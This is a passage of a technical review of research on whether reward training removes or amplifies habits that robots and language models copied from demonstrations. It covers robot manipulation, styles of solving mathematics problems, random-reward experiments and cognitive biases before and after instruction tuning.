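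The experiments only partly support the explanation in the proof, which is about what the robot can discover during practice. On a simulated lifting task, the researchers varied which clone collected practice runs and which proposed motions afterwards. The robot succeeded 83 percent of the time when the ordinary clone practiced and the posterior clone proposed the motions, about the same as when the posterior clone did both, compared with 68 percent when the ordinary clone did both. So the posterior clone's wider choice of motions mattered when the robot acted after practice.

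### Rewarding robots for finishing sooner

Lei and colleagues trained robots on eight real tasks, including pouring, folding towels and juicing oranges. They started with policies trained to copy teleoperators, updated these policies repeatedly on the robots' recorded attempts, and then trained them briefly during live practice. The reward in most tasks was 1 for success, minus a small amount for every time step and for jerky motion. In one task, pushing a T-shaped block into place, the reward also penalized hesitation directly by subtracting a point at every step in which the block barely moved.

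A clone that used ordinary camera images succeeded 45 percent of the time on average, and one that used three-dimensional points succeeded 68 percent. Training on recorded attempts raised the success rate to 92 percent, and the final robots succeeded in all 1,000 test runs. They were about as fast as skilled teleoperators, and faster on several tasks.

Most of the failures that disappeared during reward training were probably not human errors. In a bowling task, the clone given camera images succeeded 14 percent of the time, while the one given three-dimensional points succeeded 80 percent of the time. If both learned from the same demonstrations, as seems likely, the difference must come from how well they perceived and copied the task. Gains in speed are better evidence that reward training can remove a human fault, because teleoperators are slow.

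The company Physical Intelligence also made time part of the reward. In π*0.6 (2025), a robot loses one point per time step until it succeeds, and many more if it fails. A network learns to predict how much longer the task will take, and the system uses these predictions to label recorded actions as better or worse than expected. The policy then trains on the actions together with their labels, and the robot runs with the label set to "positive." This resembles copying successful people, but many of the examples come from the robot's own attempts.

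On the two hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, adding data from practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Some of this data included corrections by human experts, who took over when the robot made mistakes. On a simpler laundry task, two rounds of practice without corrections still raised successes per hour by 50 percent. Most of the second round's gain came from speed, because the success rate was already above 90 percent.

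When the robot assembled cardboard boxes, its successes per hour fell after the first round of practice, then rose to about twice the starting level after the second. Someone who stopped after one round might have concluded that reward training could not make the robot faster.

### Faster than the people it copied

In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) report the clearest comparison between people, a clone and the same robot after reward training. They began with a large policy trained on many robot demonstrations, then trained it further on one to ten hours of teleoperation for each of four precise tasks, including driving a tiny screw and plugging in an Ethernet cable. They froze this clone and trained a small network to adjust the clone's proposed motions. A person judged each attempt a success or a failure, and sometimes took over to correct the robot.

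Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) gives the median time for inserting the cable. The robot takes 50 steps a second.

| Who controls the robot | Median steps | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| A person, by remote control | 146 | 2.9 |
| The clone | 228 | 4.6 |
| The clone after reward training | 66 | 1.3 |

After learning to copy the operators, the robot took over 50% longer than they did. Reward training then made it faster than the operators, and half of its runs after that training were faster than every demonstration. Because it remained as reliable as before, the slower motion was an inherited error by this report's definition. However, the operators worked by remote control, so this result does not show that the robot is faster than people plugging in a cable by hand.

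The reward had no term for speed, but discounting made slower successes worth less, as it did in Minecraft. With a discount of 0.1 percent per step, for example, a success after 66 steps would be worth 0.94 and one after 228 steps would be worth 0.80.

The robot's method also changed. The clone would often approach the port, back off slightly, adjust and try again, sometimes several times. After reward training, the robot usually pushed the connector in with one smooth motion, and if that failed, it kept pressing and wiggled the connector until it slid in. Xu and colleagues found no such wiggling in the demonstrations. They don't report how often the operators backed off and tried again, so the clone may have copied these retries, exaggerated them or developed them by itself.

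A robot can discover a new motion like this although training holds it near the clone. Xu and colleagues' training minimizes

$$-Q(a) + \beta\,\lVert a-\tilde a\rVert^2,$$

where $a$ is the robot's motion, $\tilde a$ is the motion proposed by the clone, $Q(a)$ is the predicted reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The penalty depends on how far the motion is from the clone's proposal, not on how often the clone would have made it. A small wiggle therefore costs little even if the clone never wiggles, whereas the usual KL penalty can be infinite for an action the clone never takes.

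Removing this penalty hurt performance on the cable task more than removing any other part of the method. But a method that keeps the robot closer to the clone, by letting it choose only among motions the clone can generate, gained much less speed than the full method while reaching a similar success rate. Further cloning on the experts' corrections, which were made at human speed, had a similar result. These comparisons cover only the cable task, and the methods differ in several ways, but the results suggest that a robot can become reliable while still moving at its teacher's pace.

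### The faults that practice did not remove

Xu and colleagues used reward training only on the hardest phase of each task, typically 5 to 20 seconds of a task lasting 30 to 120 seconds, and the clone still did the rest. If a one-minute task has a 15-second insertion and reward training makes the insertion three times as fast, the whole task still takes 50 seconds. Any slowness in picking up the cable or carrying it to the port remains because those phases get no reward training.

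In *π*0.6*, the trained robot still failed some stages of box assembly, mostly because it ran out of time. The delays may come from slow human demonstrations or from the robot's own retries, but the researchers don't compare its pace with that of its operators. They also describe its exploration as largely greedy, meaning it mostly repeats what already seems best, with some random variation. Such a robot may miss a faster method if neither the clone it started from nor its human helpers ever try it.

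The corrections could also preserve human errors. The system labels every action in an expert's correction as positive, regardless of the value the network predicts for it. *π*0.6* justifies this by assuming that experts always correct well, but also acknowledges that their corrections vary in quality and can't be expected to improve things like speed. If an expert corrects the robot with an unnecessarily slow motion, the policy learns that motion as a good one. Practice without corrections avoids this, but the robot then has to recover from mistakes on its own.

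In the most specific test of removing an error, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar centered and facing up. The researchers laid the shirt out in a way that often made the existing policy fail. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no corrections or new demonstrations, the robot succeeded 97 percent of the time. This shows that reward can quickly remove a particular mistake when the reward depends on avoiding it. But it isn't known whether any operator had folded shirts with the collar down, so the policy may not have copied the mistake from people.

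Of the faults in these studies, slow motion is the one with the strongest evidence that it came from people and that reward training can remove it. Practice also greatly reduced hesitation and failed attempts, but without counts of these in the demonstrations, we can't tell how many came from people.

### A robot that learned its habits without people

One way to test whether human habits are especially hard to remove is to look at a robot first trained with reward instead of demonstrations. In *ADEPT*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot arms with many-fingered hands to pick up 16 simple shapes, such as cylinders and cones, and move them into a given position. One of the arms practiced for the equivalent of 57 years. The researchers then used more reward training to teach it to insert pegs into holes and place plates in a rack.

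Before this second stage, the arm could lift a peg and carry it toward the hole but never inserted the peg fully. Ordinary reward training made the arm worse, and within a few updates it could no longer position the peg. A KL penalty did not prevent this decline, but cutting the policy's learning rate to a hundredth of its usual value did. With that change and two other precautions, all five training runs reached the final level of difficulty. When the researchers added a KL penalty at the lower rate, all five runs again ended with no successes, perhaps because the penalty kept the arm from learning to insert the peg.

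The successful arm mostly kept the grasps it had already learned and made them more precise. One would expect it to keep habits that don't affect reward, and the insertion reward doesn't depend on how the hand holds the peg as long as the peg goes in. Arms that learned insertion from random actions often ended up with awkward-looking grasps that varied from run to run. Occasional grasps around the bottom of the peg, which got in the way of insertion, disappeared.

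A policy can therefore keep its early habits even if it never copied a person. If a robot trained to copy people keeps their way of holding an object, that alone doesn't show that human behavior is unusually persistent. A natural-looking grasp also doesn't show that a robot learned it from people, since Lee and colleagues' arm developed such grasps through reward alone.

Early habits don't always limit what a robot can learn. The plates were larger and flatter than the shapes in the first stage, and none of the arm's existing grasps worked on them, but further reward training taught it to grasp plates and to flip an upside-down plate over before picking it up again. The researchers then trained a camera-guided version to copy this policy, and on a real robot it placed the plate correctly in six of ten attempts.

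This is consistent with the example of the jammed drawer, where lifting and pressing were separate actions with a probability of exactly zero. Here, the arm could already reach for a plate, and its failed grasps put its fingers close to where they needed to be, so small random changes could produce a better grasp. Lee and colleagues expect that tasks that have little in common with the first stage would need broader early training.

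The robots finished each task in 5 to 10 seconds, whereas human demonstrations with a two-fingered gripper took 20 to 70 seconds. Much of the difference probably comes from the hardware. A many-fingered hand can turn a peg while holding it, but the people using the gripper had to set the peg down on a fixture and pick it up again.

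## Language models trained on mathematics: one copied way of solving problems takes over

We can't tell from the robot studies how many of the robots' hesitations and retries came from people, because nobody had counted these habits in the demonstrations. With language models, researchers can avoid this problem by training a model from scratch and choosing all of its training data. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Echo Chamber* with models of 150 million and one billion parameters, both tiny by current standards.

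The models' training data combined general mathematical text with up to three collections of solved problems, each in a style that a simple program can recognize.

| Collection | Solved problems | Style | Written by |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million | Plain code: a short Python program | GPT-3.5 |
| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million | Tagged code: Python between special tags | Mixtral-8x7B |
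| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million | Prose: ordinary sentences and algebra | Llama-3.1-405B |

Language models wrote all three collections, as the last column shows. The experiments therefore show what reward training does to copied habits, but not whether human errors survive it.

### One style replaces the others

Zhao and colleagues then trained each model on grade-school word problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They mostly used PPO, a common policy gradient method. When an answer contained code, they ran the code and used its output as the final answer, so a model that wrote code didn't have to do the arithmetic itself.

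A small model trained on all three collections at first answered in a mixture of styles. Before it finished its first pass through the training problems, nearly all its answers were in plain code. Its accuracy rose fastest during this switch.

To find out whether the model lost anything in the process, the researchers measured *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is

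$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a clone solves each problem in a test 5 percent of the time. Its pass@1 is 5 percent, but its pass@64 is 96 percent. If reward training produces a model that always solves 60 percent of the problems and never solves the rest, pass@1 rises and pass@64 falls, both to 60 percent. A high pass@k for large $k$ indicates good coverage.

In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, pass@64 fell slightly toward the end of training when the KL penalty had a weight of 0.001. With a weight of 0.01, the model kept writing some answers in prose, pass@64 held steady, and pass@1 ended up about the same. Removing the penalty gave results similar to those with a weight of 0.001.

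Some prose survived at a penalty weight of 0.01, which is a little surprising. By the formula for a penalized policy, a five-point difference in accuracy at that weight should multiply the odds against the less accurate style by about 150. Prose may have survived on problems where it did about as well as code, or training may have ended before it disappeared. With GRPO, another policy-gradient algorithm, plain code took over even under the stronger penalty.

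In *expert iteration*, each round collects the latest model's correct answers and trains a fresh copy of the original model to imitate them. This method changed the mixture of styles much less than PPO did, but it also improved accuracy less. One small model reached 60 percent on the grade-school problems with PPO but stayed below 45 percent after three rounds of expert iteration.

Reward training improved accuracy as well as selecting a style. After reward training on grade-school problems alone, the larger model pretrained on all three collections improved from 33.4 to 43.8 percent on MATH-500, a set of harder competition problems. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4.5 to classify the mistakes that their larger models had stopped making. Most were misread questions or faulty logic, and relatively few were arithmetic errors.

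### When the less accurate style won

In most runs with small models, the style that took over was the one that had been most accurate after pretraining, which was not always the most common. One small model was pretrained on the plain-code collection once and the tagged-code collection four times. When reward training began, 62 percent of its answers were in tagged code and 28 percent in plain code, but plain code took over before the model had finished its first pass through the training problems.

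This can happen even though policy gradient favors whatever is already common. If the remaining 10 percent of answers were all wrong, plain code would have started catching up immediately as long as its accuracy was at least 9 percent higher in relative terms, for example 44 percent correct against 40.

Zhao and colleagues then doubled the tagged code, training another small model on eight passes through that collection. This model began with a similar mixture of styles, and its plain-code answers were again more accurate, but tagged code took over almost completely. Its final accuracy was lower than that of the model that had settled on plain code, and it fell further near the end of training. With GRPO, the same style took over in each of the two mixtures, and accuracy with the doubled data collapsed and didn't recover, so an unlucky run is an unlikely explanation.

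The tagged code in this model meets the definition of an inherited error. The model had copied it, a more accurate alternative was available, and reward training amplified it from roughly 60 percent of answers to nearly all. This part of the result holds even though machines wrote the copied solutions.

Zhao and colleagues call this outcome a failure of reward training but don't establish its cause. Under the growth equations with fixed rewards, the more accurate style should win eventually, though it may first lose ground for a long time. The extra reading may have made tagged code easier to improve, so that it gained accuracy faster than plain code early in training. Alternatively, plain code's lead may have been smaller than it appeared, because the researchers measured each style's accuracy only on the problems for which the model chose that style, and the model may have chosen plain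 code for easier problems. Either way, the two models began with similar mixtures and ended with opposite ones, so counting how often a clone shows a habit isn't enough to predict whether reward training will spread it.

In a billion-parameter model trained on all three collections, prose took over, even though at the start it was the rarest style and plain code was the most accurate. The model still ended up more accurate than the small model trained on the same material. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger model is better able to work out answers in ordinary language, while a small one depends on simple, predictable code. If so, the style with the most room to improve took over in the larger model, and a prediction based on initial accuracy would have been wrong.

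### Matching methods to problems

A method can also become more common because the problems it suits are common. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, tested this with arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 10 and random symbols stand for the digits. Some problems give a starting number and a list of operations, such as "add 3, then multiply by 4," and ask for the result. Others give the result and ask for the starting number.

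A solver can work forward through the operations, or start at the end and undo them. Either method can solve both kinds of problem, but working forward is simpler when the starting number is known, and working backward is simpler when the result is known.

The researchers trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to imitate solutions that worked only forward, only backward, or in a direction chosen at random for each problem. These examples had two to five operations, and the researchers then rewarded the models for correct answers to problems with six to nine. The table gives the percentage of these longer problems that each model solved before and after reward training.

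| Method copied | Finding the result, before → after | Finding the start, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1 → 99.3 | 10.7 → 11.0 |
| Backward only | 11.9 → 11.6 | 38.9 → 96.0 |
| Both, at random | 64.3 → 97.1 | 27.1 → 94.1 |

The models that had copied both methods learned within about 40 updates to work forward on one kind of problem and backward on the other. The models that had copied only one method got no better on the problems that method didn't suit, presumably because they had no other method to try.

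Krishnamurthy and colleagues then varied the share of training problems that asked for the result. When it was 50, 75 or 90 percent, the share of solutions that worked forward settled at about the same percentage, because the model had learned which method to use for which problems. In the 90 percent case, forward reasoning grew from half of the solutions to nine-tenths. Someone who only counted methods might mistake this for reward training amplifying one copied habit at the expense of another.

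To tell whether reward training has amplified an error, one therefore has to count it separately for each kind of problem. The grade-school problems in *Echo Chamber* were fairly similar, so one style may have suited nearly all of them. If so, little was lost when the other styles disappeared. But matching styles to problems can't explain why the model trained on the tagged code eight times came to use one style for almost everything, since its accuracy suffered.

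Models could learn to choose between methods from easier problems than they needed to improve a method. After reward training on problems with only two to five operations, the models that had copied both methods rose from 47 to 60 percent on the longer problems, mostly by choosing better. The models that had copied only one method got slightly worse. A method itself improved only when the training problems were harder than the copied examples. But when the researchers chained several problems together, reward training helped only if the model had already copied some two-part chains.

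### Does reward training add new abilities?

Researchers have disagreed since 2025 about whether a language model under reward training can find a better alternative to an error by itself, or must already be producing that alternative occasionally.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared public models before and after reward training in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved on a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5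 percent, while the share solved within 256 attempts steadily fell.

The trained models also failed every attempt on more problems than the original models did. Raising their temperature until their answers were as varied as the originals' closed only part of the gap. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model better at producing solutions it could already produce, but doesn't add new ones. In contrast, training a model to copy a stronger model's solutions raised the whole pass@k curve.

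A KL penalty protected the rarer solutions in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, but only at a weight of 0.01. In Yue and colleagues' test, a penalty with a weight of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower, which they don't explain. Because the weights differed, the two results don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that a penalty can't be relied on to keep a model's answers varied.

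Several later studies disagree with Yue and colleagues' conclusion, including *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026). Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, describes two others. In the first, models that could compute each of two functions learned through reward to apply one to the output of the other. In the second, reward training that began partway through pretraining raised pass@k even for large $k$.

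Qu argues that the answer depends on the model's state before reward training, particularly whether it ever produces a complete solution and whether it can carry out each step. To test this, Qu taught small models to move the first digit of a five-digit string to the end (12345 becomes 23451) and to add 3 to the first digit (12345 becomes 42345). Each problem combined two to four of these operations. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, averaged over three runs of reward training.

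| Examples copied | pass@1, before → after | pass@64, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Each operation separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| The same, plus 100 combinations | 5% → 31% | 7% → 32% |
| The same, plus 300 combinations | 19% → 87% | 53% → 97% |

The model in the first row performed each operation perfectly on its own, yet reward training taught it nothing about combining them. A hundred examples of combinations were enough for it to start learning. Reward training then raised pass@64 as well as pass@1, which is unexpected on Yue and colleagues' account.

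Another model, Gemma-3-1B, also solved none of the test problems at first, but reward training raised its pass@1 to 48 percent. Qu found in the training records that, before reward training, the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts.

The Gemma result suggests how both sides could be partly right. If a model produces a certain solution once in 10,000 attempts, a set of 128 attempts will include it only about 1 percent of the time. But the solution will appear about ten times in 100,000 training attempts, and each time the reward can make it more likely. The trained model would then seem to have gained an ability when measured by pass@128. No finite number of attempts can distinguish a solution the model never produces from one it produces very rarely.

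Qu has stronger evidence that complete solutions matter than that separate skills do. Some of the models were shown the second operation only in combinations. Even after 300 examples, they almost never performed it correctly on its own, yet reward training raised their success on combinations to between 17 and 40 percent. Tests of isolated skills can evidently miss things a model can do in context. Qu also used toy problems, and Yue and colleagues studied models of at most 32 billion parameters, so we can't infer much from either study about what the longest training runs at leading laboratories can achieve.

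For copied errors, though, both views support adding demonstrations when the clone almost never produces the correct alternative. Yue and colleagues' results also suggest that reward training can discard a rare method that was the only one that worked on certain problems.

### Training on random rewards

An agent's habits can also change when the reward is unrelated to what it does. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by giving each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability. This training raised the model's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, from a starting score of 49.4 percent.

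This model included Python code in 65 percent of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. It wrote a program and then predicted what the program would print. Answers with code were correct 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for answers without it. (A table in the paper gives 35 percent for answers without code, but only 28 is consistent with the overall score.) Training on random rewards increased the share of answers with code to 95.6 percent.

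The increase in code probably explains only part of the gain. If accuracy on answers with code and on answers without it had each stayed the same, the shift to code would have added about 10 points. When Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin every answer by saying it would use Python, accuracy rose by 15 points. They suggest that random rewards also strengthened other useful habits, such as avoiding repetition.

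#### Clipping as a possible cause

Shao and colleagues trained the model with GRPO, which samples several answers to each question, then makes the model more likely to give those that scored above the group's average and less likely to give the others. If the scores are random, each answer is equally likely to become more or less probable, so one would expect the changes to cancel out.

However, GRPO also uses *clipping*, which stops pushing a word's probability in a given direction once it has changed by more than a set proportion. If the limit is 20 percent, a word with a probability of 0.9 can rise only to 1, an increase of 11 percent, so clipping never limits its rise but does stop its fall at 0.72. For a word with a probability of 0.01, clipping stops the rise at 0.012 and the fall at 0.008. Random pushes should therefore make common words more common on balance, which would be conformist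 transmission in the strict sense.

To test the idea, Shao and colleagues turned clipping off in three different ways. Code didn't become more common over 650 training steps. Accuracy didn't reliably improve either, rising in some runs and falling in others, apparently by chance. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism open in the original paper, but they present clipping as the explanation in a February 2026 revision.

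*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this. In its experiments with the same model and coin-toss rewards, clipping was triggered at most 0.2 percent of the time, and accuracy often rose without clipping and fell with it. The study also found that clipping makes the model's output less varied, so clipping may help a common habit spread even if it didn't raise the test scores.

#### Had the model seen the test?

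The scores themselves are also in doubt, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B had very probably read the MATH-500 problems and their solutions during pretraining. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave the model the first 60 percent of each problem. It completed 54.6 percent of the problems word for word and answered 53.6 percent correctly, often without having seen what the question was. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. Qwen couldn't complete any of the problems on a test published after its release.

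Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement on these. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's arithmetic. They conclude that random rewards had mainly helped the model recall answers, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues something similar based on changes inside the model. But the new problems were long calculations, which differ from competition problems in more than novelty, so the type of task may explain part of the difference in results.

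Wu and colleagues also found that some of the apparent gain came from the model adapting to the standard chat format in which the test presented its questions. Before reward training, the model scored much worse when questions came in that format.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that random rewards improve Qwen2.5-Math when the training questions are mathematical, but bring little improvement on the same kind of test when the questions come from general conversation.

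The objection about leaked test problems applies mostly to the claim that the model got better at mathematics. It matters less for the finding that code became more common, because counting Python programs doesn't require knowing whether the model remembered the answers. The evidence that an uninformative reward can amplify a copied habit is therefore stronger than the evidence about why this happens or whether the model benefited.

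#### What correct rewards did to a bad habit

Some other models were less accurate when they wrote code. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B used code in 92 percent of its answers and was right 40 percent of the time when it did, compared with 62 percent when it didn't. Shao and colleagues found that correct rewards made this model use less code, while random rewards didn't. Averaged over the kinds of reward that changed how often it used code, about 94 percent of its improvement came from problems on which it switched from code to ordinary language. A version of OLMo2-7B used code in 98 percent of its answers and was about half as accurate with code as without. Correct rewards reduced its use of code too.

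*Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports the same contrast for Qwen2.5-7B on logic puzzles, where correct rewards reduced the use of code and random rewards had no significant effect. These comparisons include a random-reward control, which most studies lack, so they are good evidence that the content of the reward can remove a copied habit that lowers performance. They don't show that the habit came from people. Qwen's developers haven't disclosed the mathematical training data, and at least some of it was machine-written.

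### Errors that tests do not register

The reward in these experiments depends only on the final answer, so if two habits are rewarded equally, policy gradient should make the more common one even more common and the other rarer.

Zhao and colleagues recorded a harmless example. The note at the start of a Python program that explains what it does can be enclosed in single or double quotation marks, and the choice doesn't affect the program's output. One of their small models, pretrained only on plain code, used both kinds of mark after pretraining but settled on one during reward training. This fits the prediction if that kind was already more common, but it may also have spread because it happened to appear in better programs.

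Bad reasoning that leads to a correct answer is a more serious example. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to problems that their models rarely got right. Of 25 such grade-school problems that the original model had solved, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. On competition problems, the figures were 5 of 6 for the original model and 4 of 6 for the trained model. These samples are too small to show whether reward training made invalid reasoning more common, and the problems weren't typical.

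Security flaws in software would be a better test, because they are common and important, and programs that contain them can still pass every test. Suppose a website looks up customers by inserting whatever name a visitor types directly into a database command. Tests with ordinary names will pass, but an attacker can type a "name" that contains another command and copy or delete the whole database. A safer program that handles the name separately from the command passes the same tests.

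Suppose a clone writes the unsafe version of a program 40 percent of the time, the safe version 20 percent of the time, and a program that fails the tests the other 40 percent. If policy gradient training gives a reward of 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing, the unsafe share of passing programs rises from 67 percent to about 89 percent by the time failures fall to 1 percent.

A brief search found no study that counts security flaws in a model's code before and after training on tests alone, so this prediction is untested. The closest studies add security to the reward. In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) reward code in which a second model finds no flaw. Without this part of the reward, the code is much less secure. But this comparison doesn't show what a reward for passing tests would do, because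 the remaining reward is for resembling the length and structure of the model's earlier code. They used this reward instead of tests because good tests for so many different tasks would have been too expensive.

*SecureCodeRL* (2026) comes closer to the question by penalizing programs that pass their tests but trigger warnings from an automatic security scanner. But the scanner flagged none of the programs in the small pilot, so there were no detected flaws for training to increase or reduce.

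The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could take a model that writes both safe and unsafe solutions to the same tasks, reward one copy for passing tests and another at random, and compare both with the original. They would need to measure the share of passing programs that are unsafe, since the number of unsafe ones could rise just because more programs pass.

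## Human biases of judgment in language models before and after fine-tuning

Most language models learn mainly from text that people wrote, unlike the models in *Echo Chamber*, which copied solutions written by other machines. People make predictable mistakes of judgment, which psychologists call *cognitive biases*. One of the best known is *anchoring*, in which people's estimates shift toward a number they have just heard, even if it is irrelevant. Researchers have adapted psychologists' tests for these biases to language models, and a few have run them at several stages of training.

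### Scoring a bias

To measure a bias, researchers ask a model two versions of the same question, one neutral and one with an added element that shouldn't affect the answer. In an example from *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025), the model plays a quality manager at a semiconductor company who must decide what percentage of the testing equipment to set aside for a new procedure. The neutral version asks only for the percentage, while the other first asks whether the manager intends to set aside more than 74 percent.

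If $a_1$ is the neutral answer and $a_2$ is the answer after the anchor, the score is

$$\frac{k\,(a_1-a_2)}{\max(a_1,a_2)},$$

where $k$ is 1 or −1, whichever makes a shift in the human direction positive. A model that answers 50 percent to the neutral version and 60 percent after the anchor scores 10/60, or 0.17. A negative score means that the model moved the opposite way from people. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, divides by the length of the answer scale instead, so the same shift would score 0.10. Scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

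A model that always picks the last option will give the same answer to both versions and score zero, so a score of zero doesn't always mean good judgment.

A high score doesn't always mean an inherited error either. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* points out that the biases and mental shortcuts people rely on work well in many circumstances. In the equipment example, the 74 percent could be a useful hint about what colleagues consider normal. Errors are easier to identify in logic problems, which have correct answers.

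### Biases that appeared after instruction tuning

*Instruction tuning* is further cloning, on examples of requests and good responses. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) tested several models before and after instruction tuning for biases including the *certainty effect*. Given a choice between a 20 percent chance of $4,000 and a 25 percent chance of $3,000, people tend to take the first, which is worth more on average. When both chances are multiplied by four, to 80 and 100 percent, many people switch to the certain $3,000, although the first option is still worth more on average.

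They also tested for *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. "All diamonds are gems; some gems are transparent; therefore some diamonds are transparent" sounds right but is invalid, because the transparent gems might all be other stones. The belief scores below measure how much more accurate a model is when believability points to the correct answer than when the argument is about made-up things. One score covers valid arguments with believable conclusions, and the other covers invalid arguments with unbelievable ones.

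| Model | Stage | Certainty | Belief, valid | Belief, invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Pretrained | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| DaVinci-002 | Instruction-tuned | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| DaVinci-003 | Also rewarded using human feedback | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 | Pretrained | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | Instruction-tuned | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral | Pretrained | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
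| Mistral-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Every score rose after instruction tuning, though T5's increase on the certainty effect could be due to chance. Only the comparison between DaVinci-002 and DaVinci-003 involves reward training, and it is hard to interpret because OpenAI hasn't published exactly how its versions differ.

Results were less consistent for the *decoy effect*, in which adding a clearly inferior product makes a similar but better one more attractive. When the decoy favored the more expensive product, T5's score fell from 0.02 to −0.18 after instruction tuning. The tuned model chose the expensive product nearly every time even without a decoy, so adding one could hardly increase that share.

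Instruction tuning may have created these biases, or it may have enabled the models to show biases they already had. In the decoy test, pretrained GPT-3 almost always chose the last option, so its choices revealed little about how it weighed prices. When Itzhak and colleagues (2023) added a few unrelated sample questions to the prompt, such as a choice between a white shirt and a black one, pretrained Mistral's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned model's. Pretrained Mistral seems to have had the bias already but needed examples of the question format to show it. The other pretrained models' scores stayed low, so this explanation may not apply to them.

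### Swapping the fine-tuning data

To find out which stage is responsible, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for two models that responded differently to instruction tuning. They chose OLMo-7B and T5-11B, which have 7 and 11 billion parameters. These are the scores before and after each model's original instruction tuning:

| Model | Belief, valid | Belief, invalid | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
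| T5, before → after | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.03 → 0.39 | 0.09 → 0.17 |
| OLMo, before → after | 0.04 → −0.32 | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.00 → −0.13 |

For valid arguments, belief bias rose in T5 and fell in OLMo, but OLMo had not become more logical. Its score of −0.32 means it was 32 percentage points worse at recognizing valid arguments when they had believable conclusions than when they were about made-up things. A model that tended to call any argument about real things invalid would get a negative score for valid arguments and a positive one for invalid arguments, as OLMo did.

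The researchers then trained each model on its own instruction data and on the other's. OLMo's original data, Tulu-2, consists of conversations, while T5's, Flan, covers more than 1,000 language tasks. They trained each of the four combinations three times with different random seeds, which affect things like the order of the examples, and scored the resulting 12 models on 32 biases. The average scores on three of these biases illustrate two different patterns:

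| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief, valid | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

Belief bias depended on the pretrained model, and so did the *framing effect*, in which people prefer a treatment with a 90 percent survival rate to one with a 10 percent death rate. *Loss aversion*, giving losses more weight than equal gains, depended on the instruction data. However, the developers' own tuned versions of OLMo and T5 both scored close to zero on loss aversion, so its link to the instruction data may be a coincidence.

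The random seed also affected the scores. Three copies of OLMo trained on the same data scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for *status quo bias*, the preference for leaving things as they are. Someone who trained only one copy could have concluded that OLMo had either this bias or its reverse.

To compare all 32 biases at once, the researchers treated each model's scores as a point in a space with 32 dimensions. They then checked whether the points grouped better by pretrained model or by instruction data, using several measures. One is the silhouette score. If a model's average distance is $a$ from the others in its own group and $b$ from those in the other group, its silhouette score is

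$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

The average over all models is near 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 for groups that overlap. The researchers repeated the analysis with separate scores for about 6,000 individual scenarios and again with six models that other teams made from Llama 2 and Mistral.

| Models grouped by | OLMo and T5, 32 biases | OLMo and T5, scenarios | Llama 2 and Mistral, scenarios |
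|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
| Instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| Pretrained model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| Automatic grouping | 0.104 | 0.052 | 0.089 |

Grouping by pretrained model worked better than grouping by instruction data in all three analyses. It also did at least as well as an algorithm that looked for two groups without information about the models' training. Itzhak and colleagues (2025) conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining and that instruction tuning adjusts them only slightly.

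The ranking is convincing, but a silhouette score of 0.1 is low. On the 32 biases, models with different pretraining were only about 12 percent farther apart than models that shared it. The difference for instruction data was 4 percent. Knowing which pretrained model a tuned model started from therefore helps only a little in predicting its biases.

### How far the swap supports the conclusion

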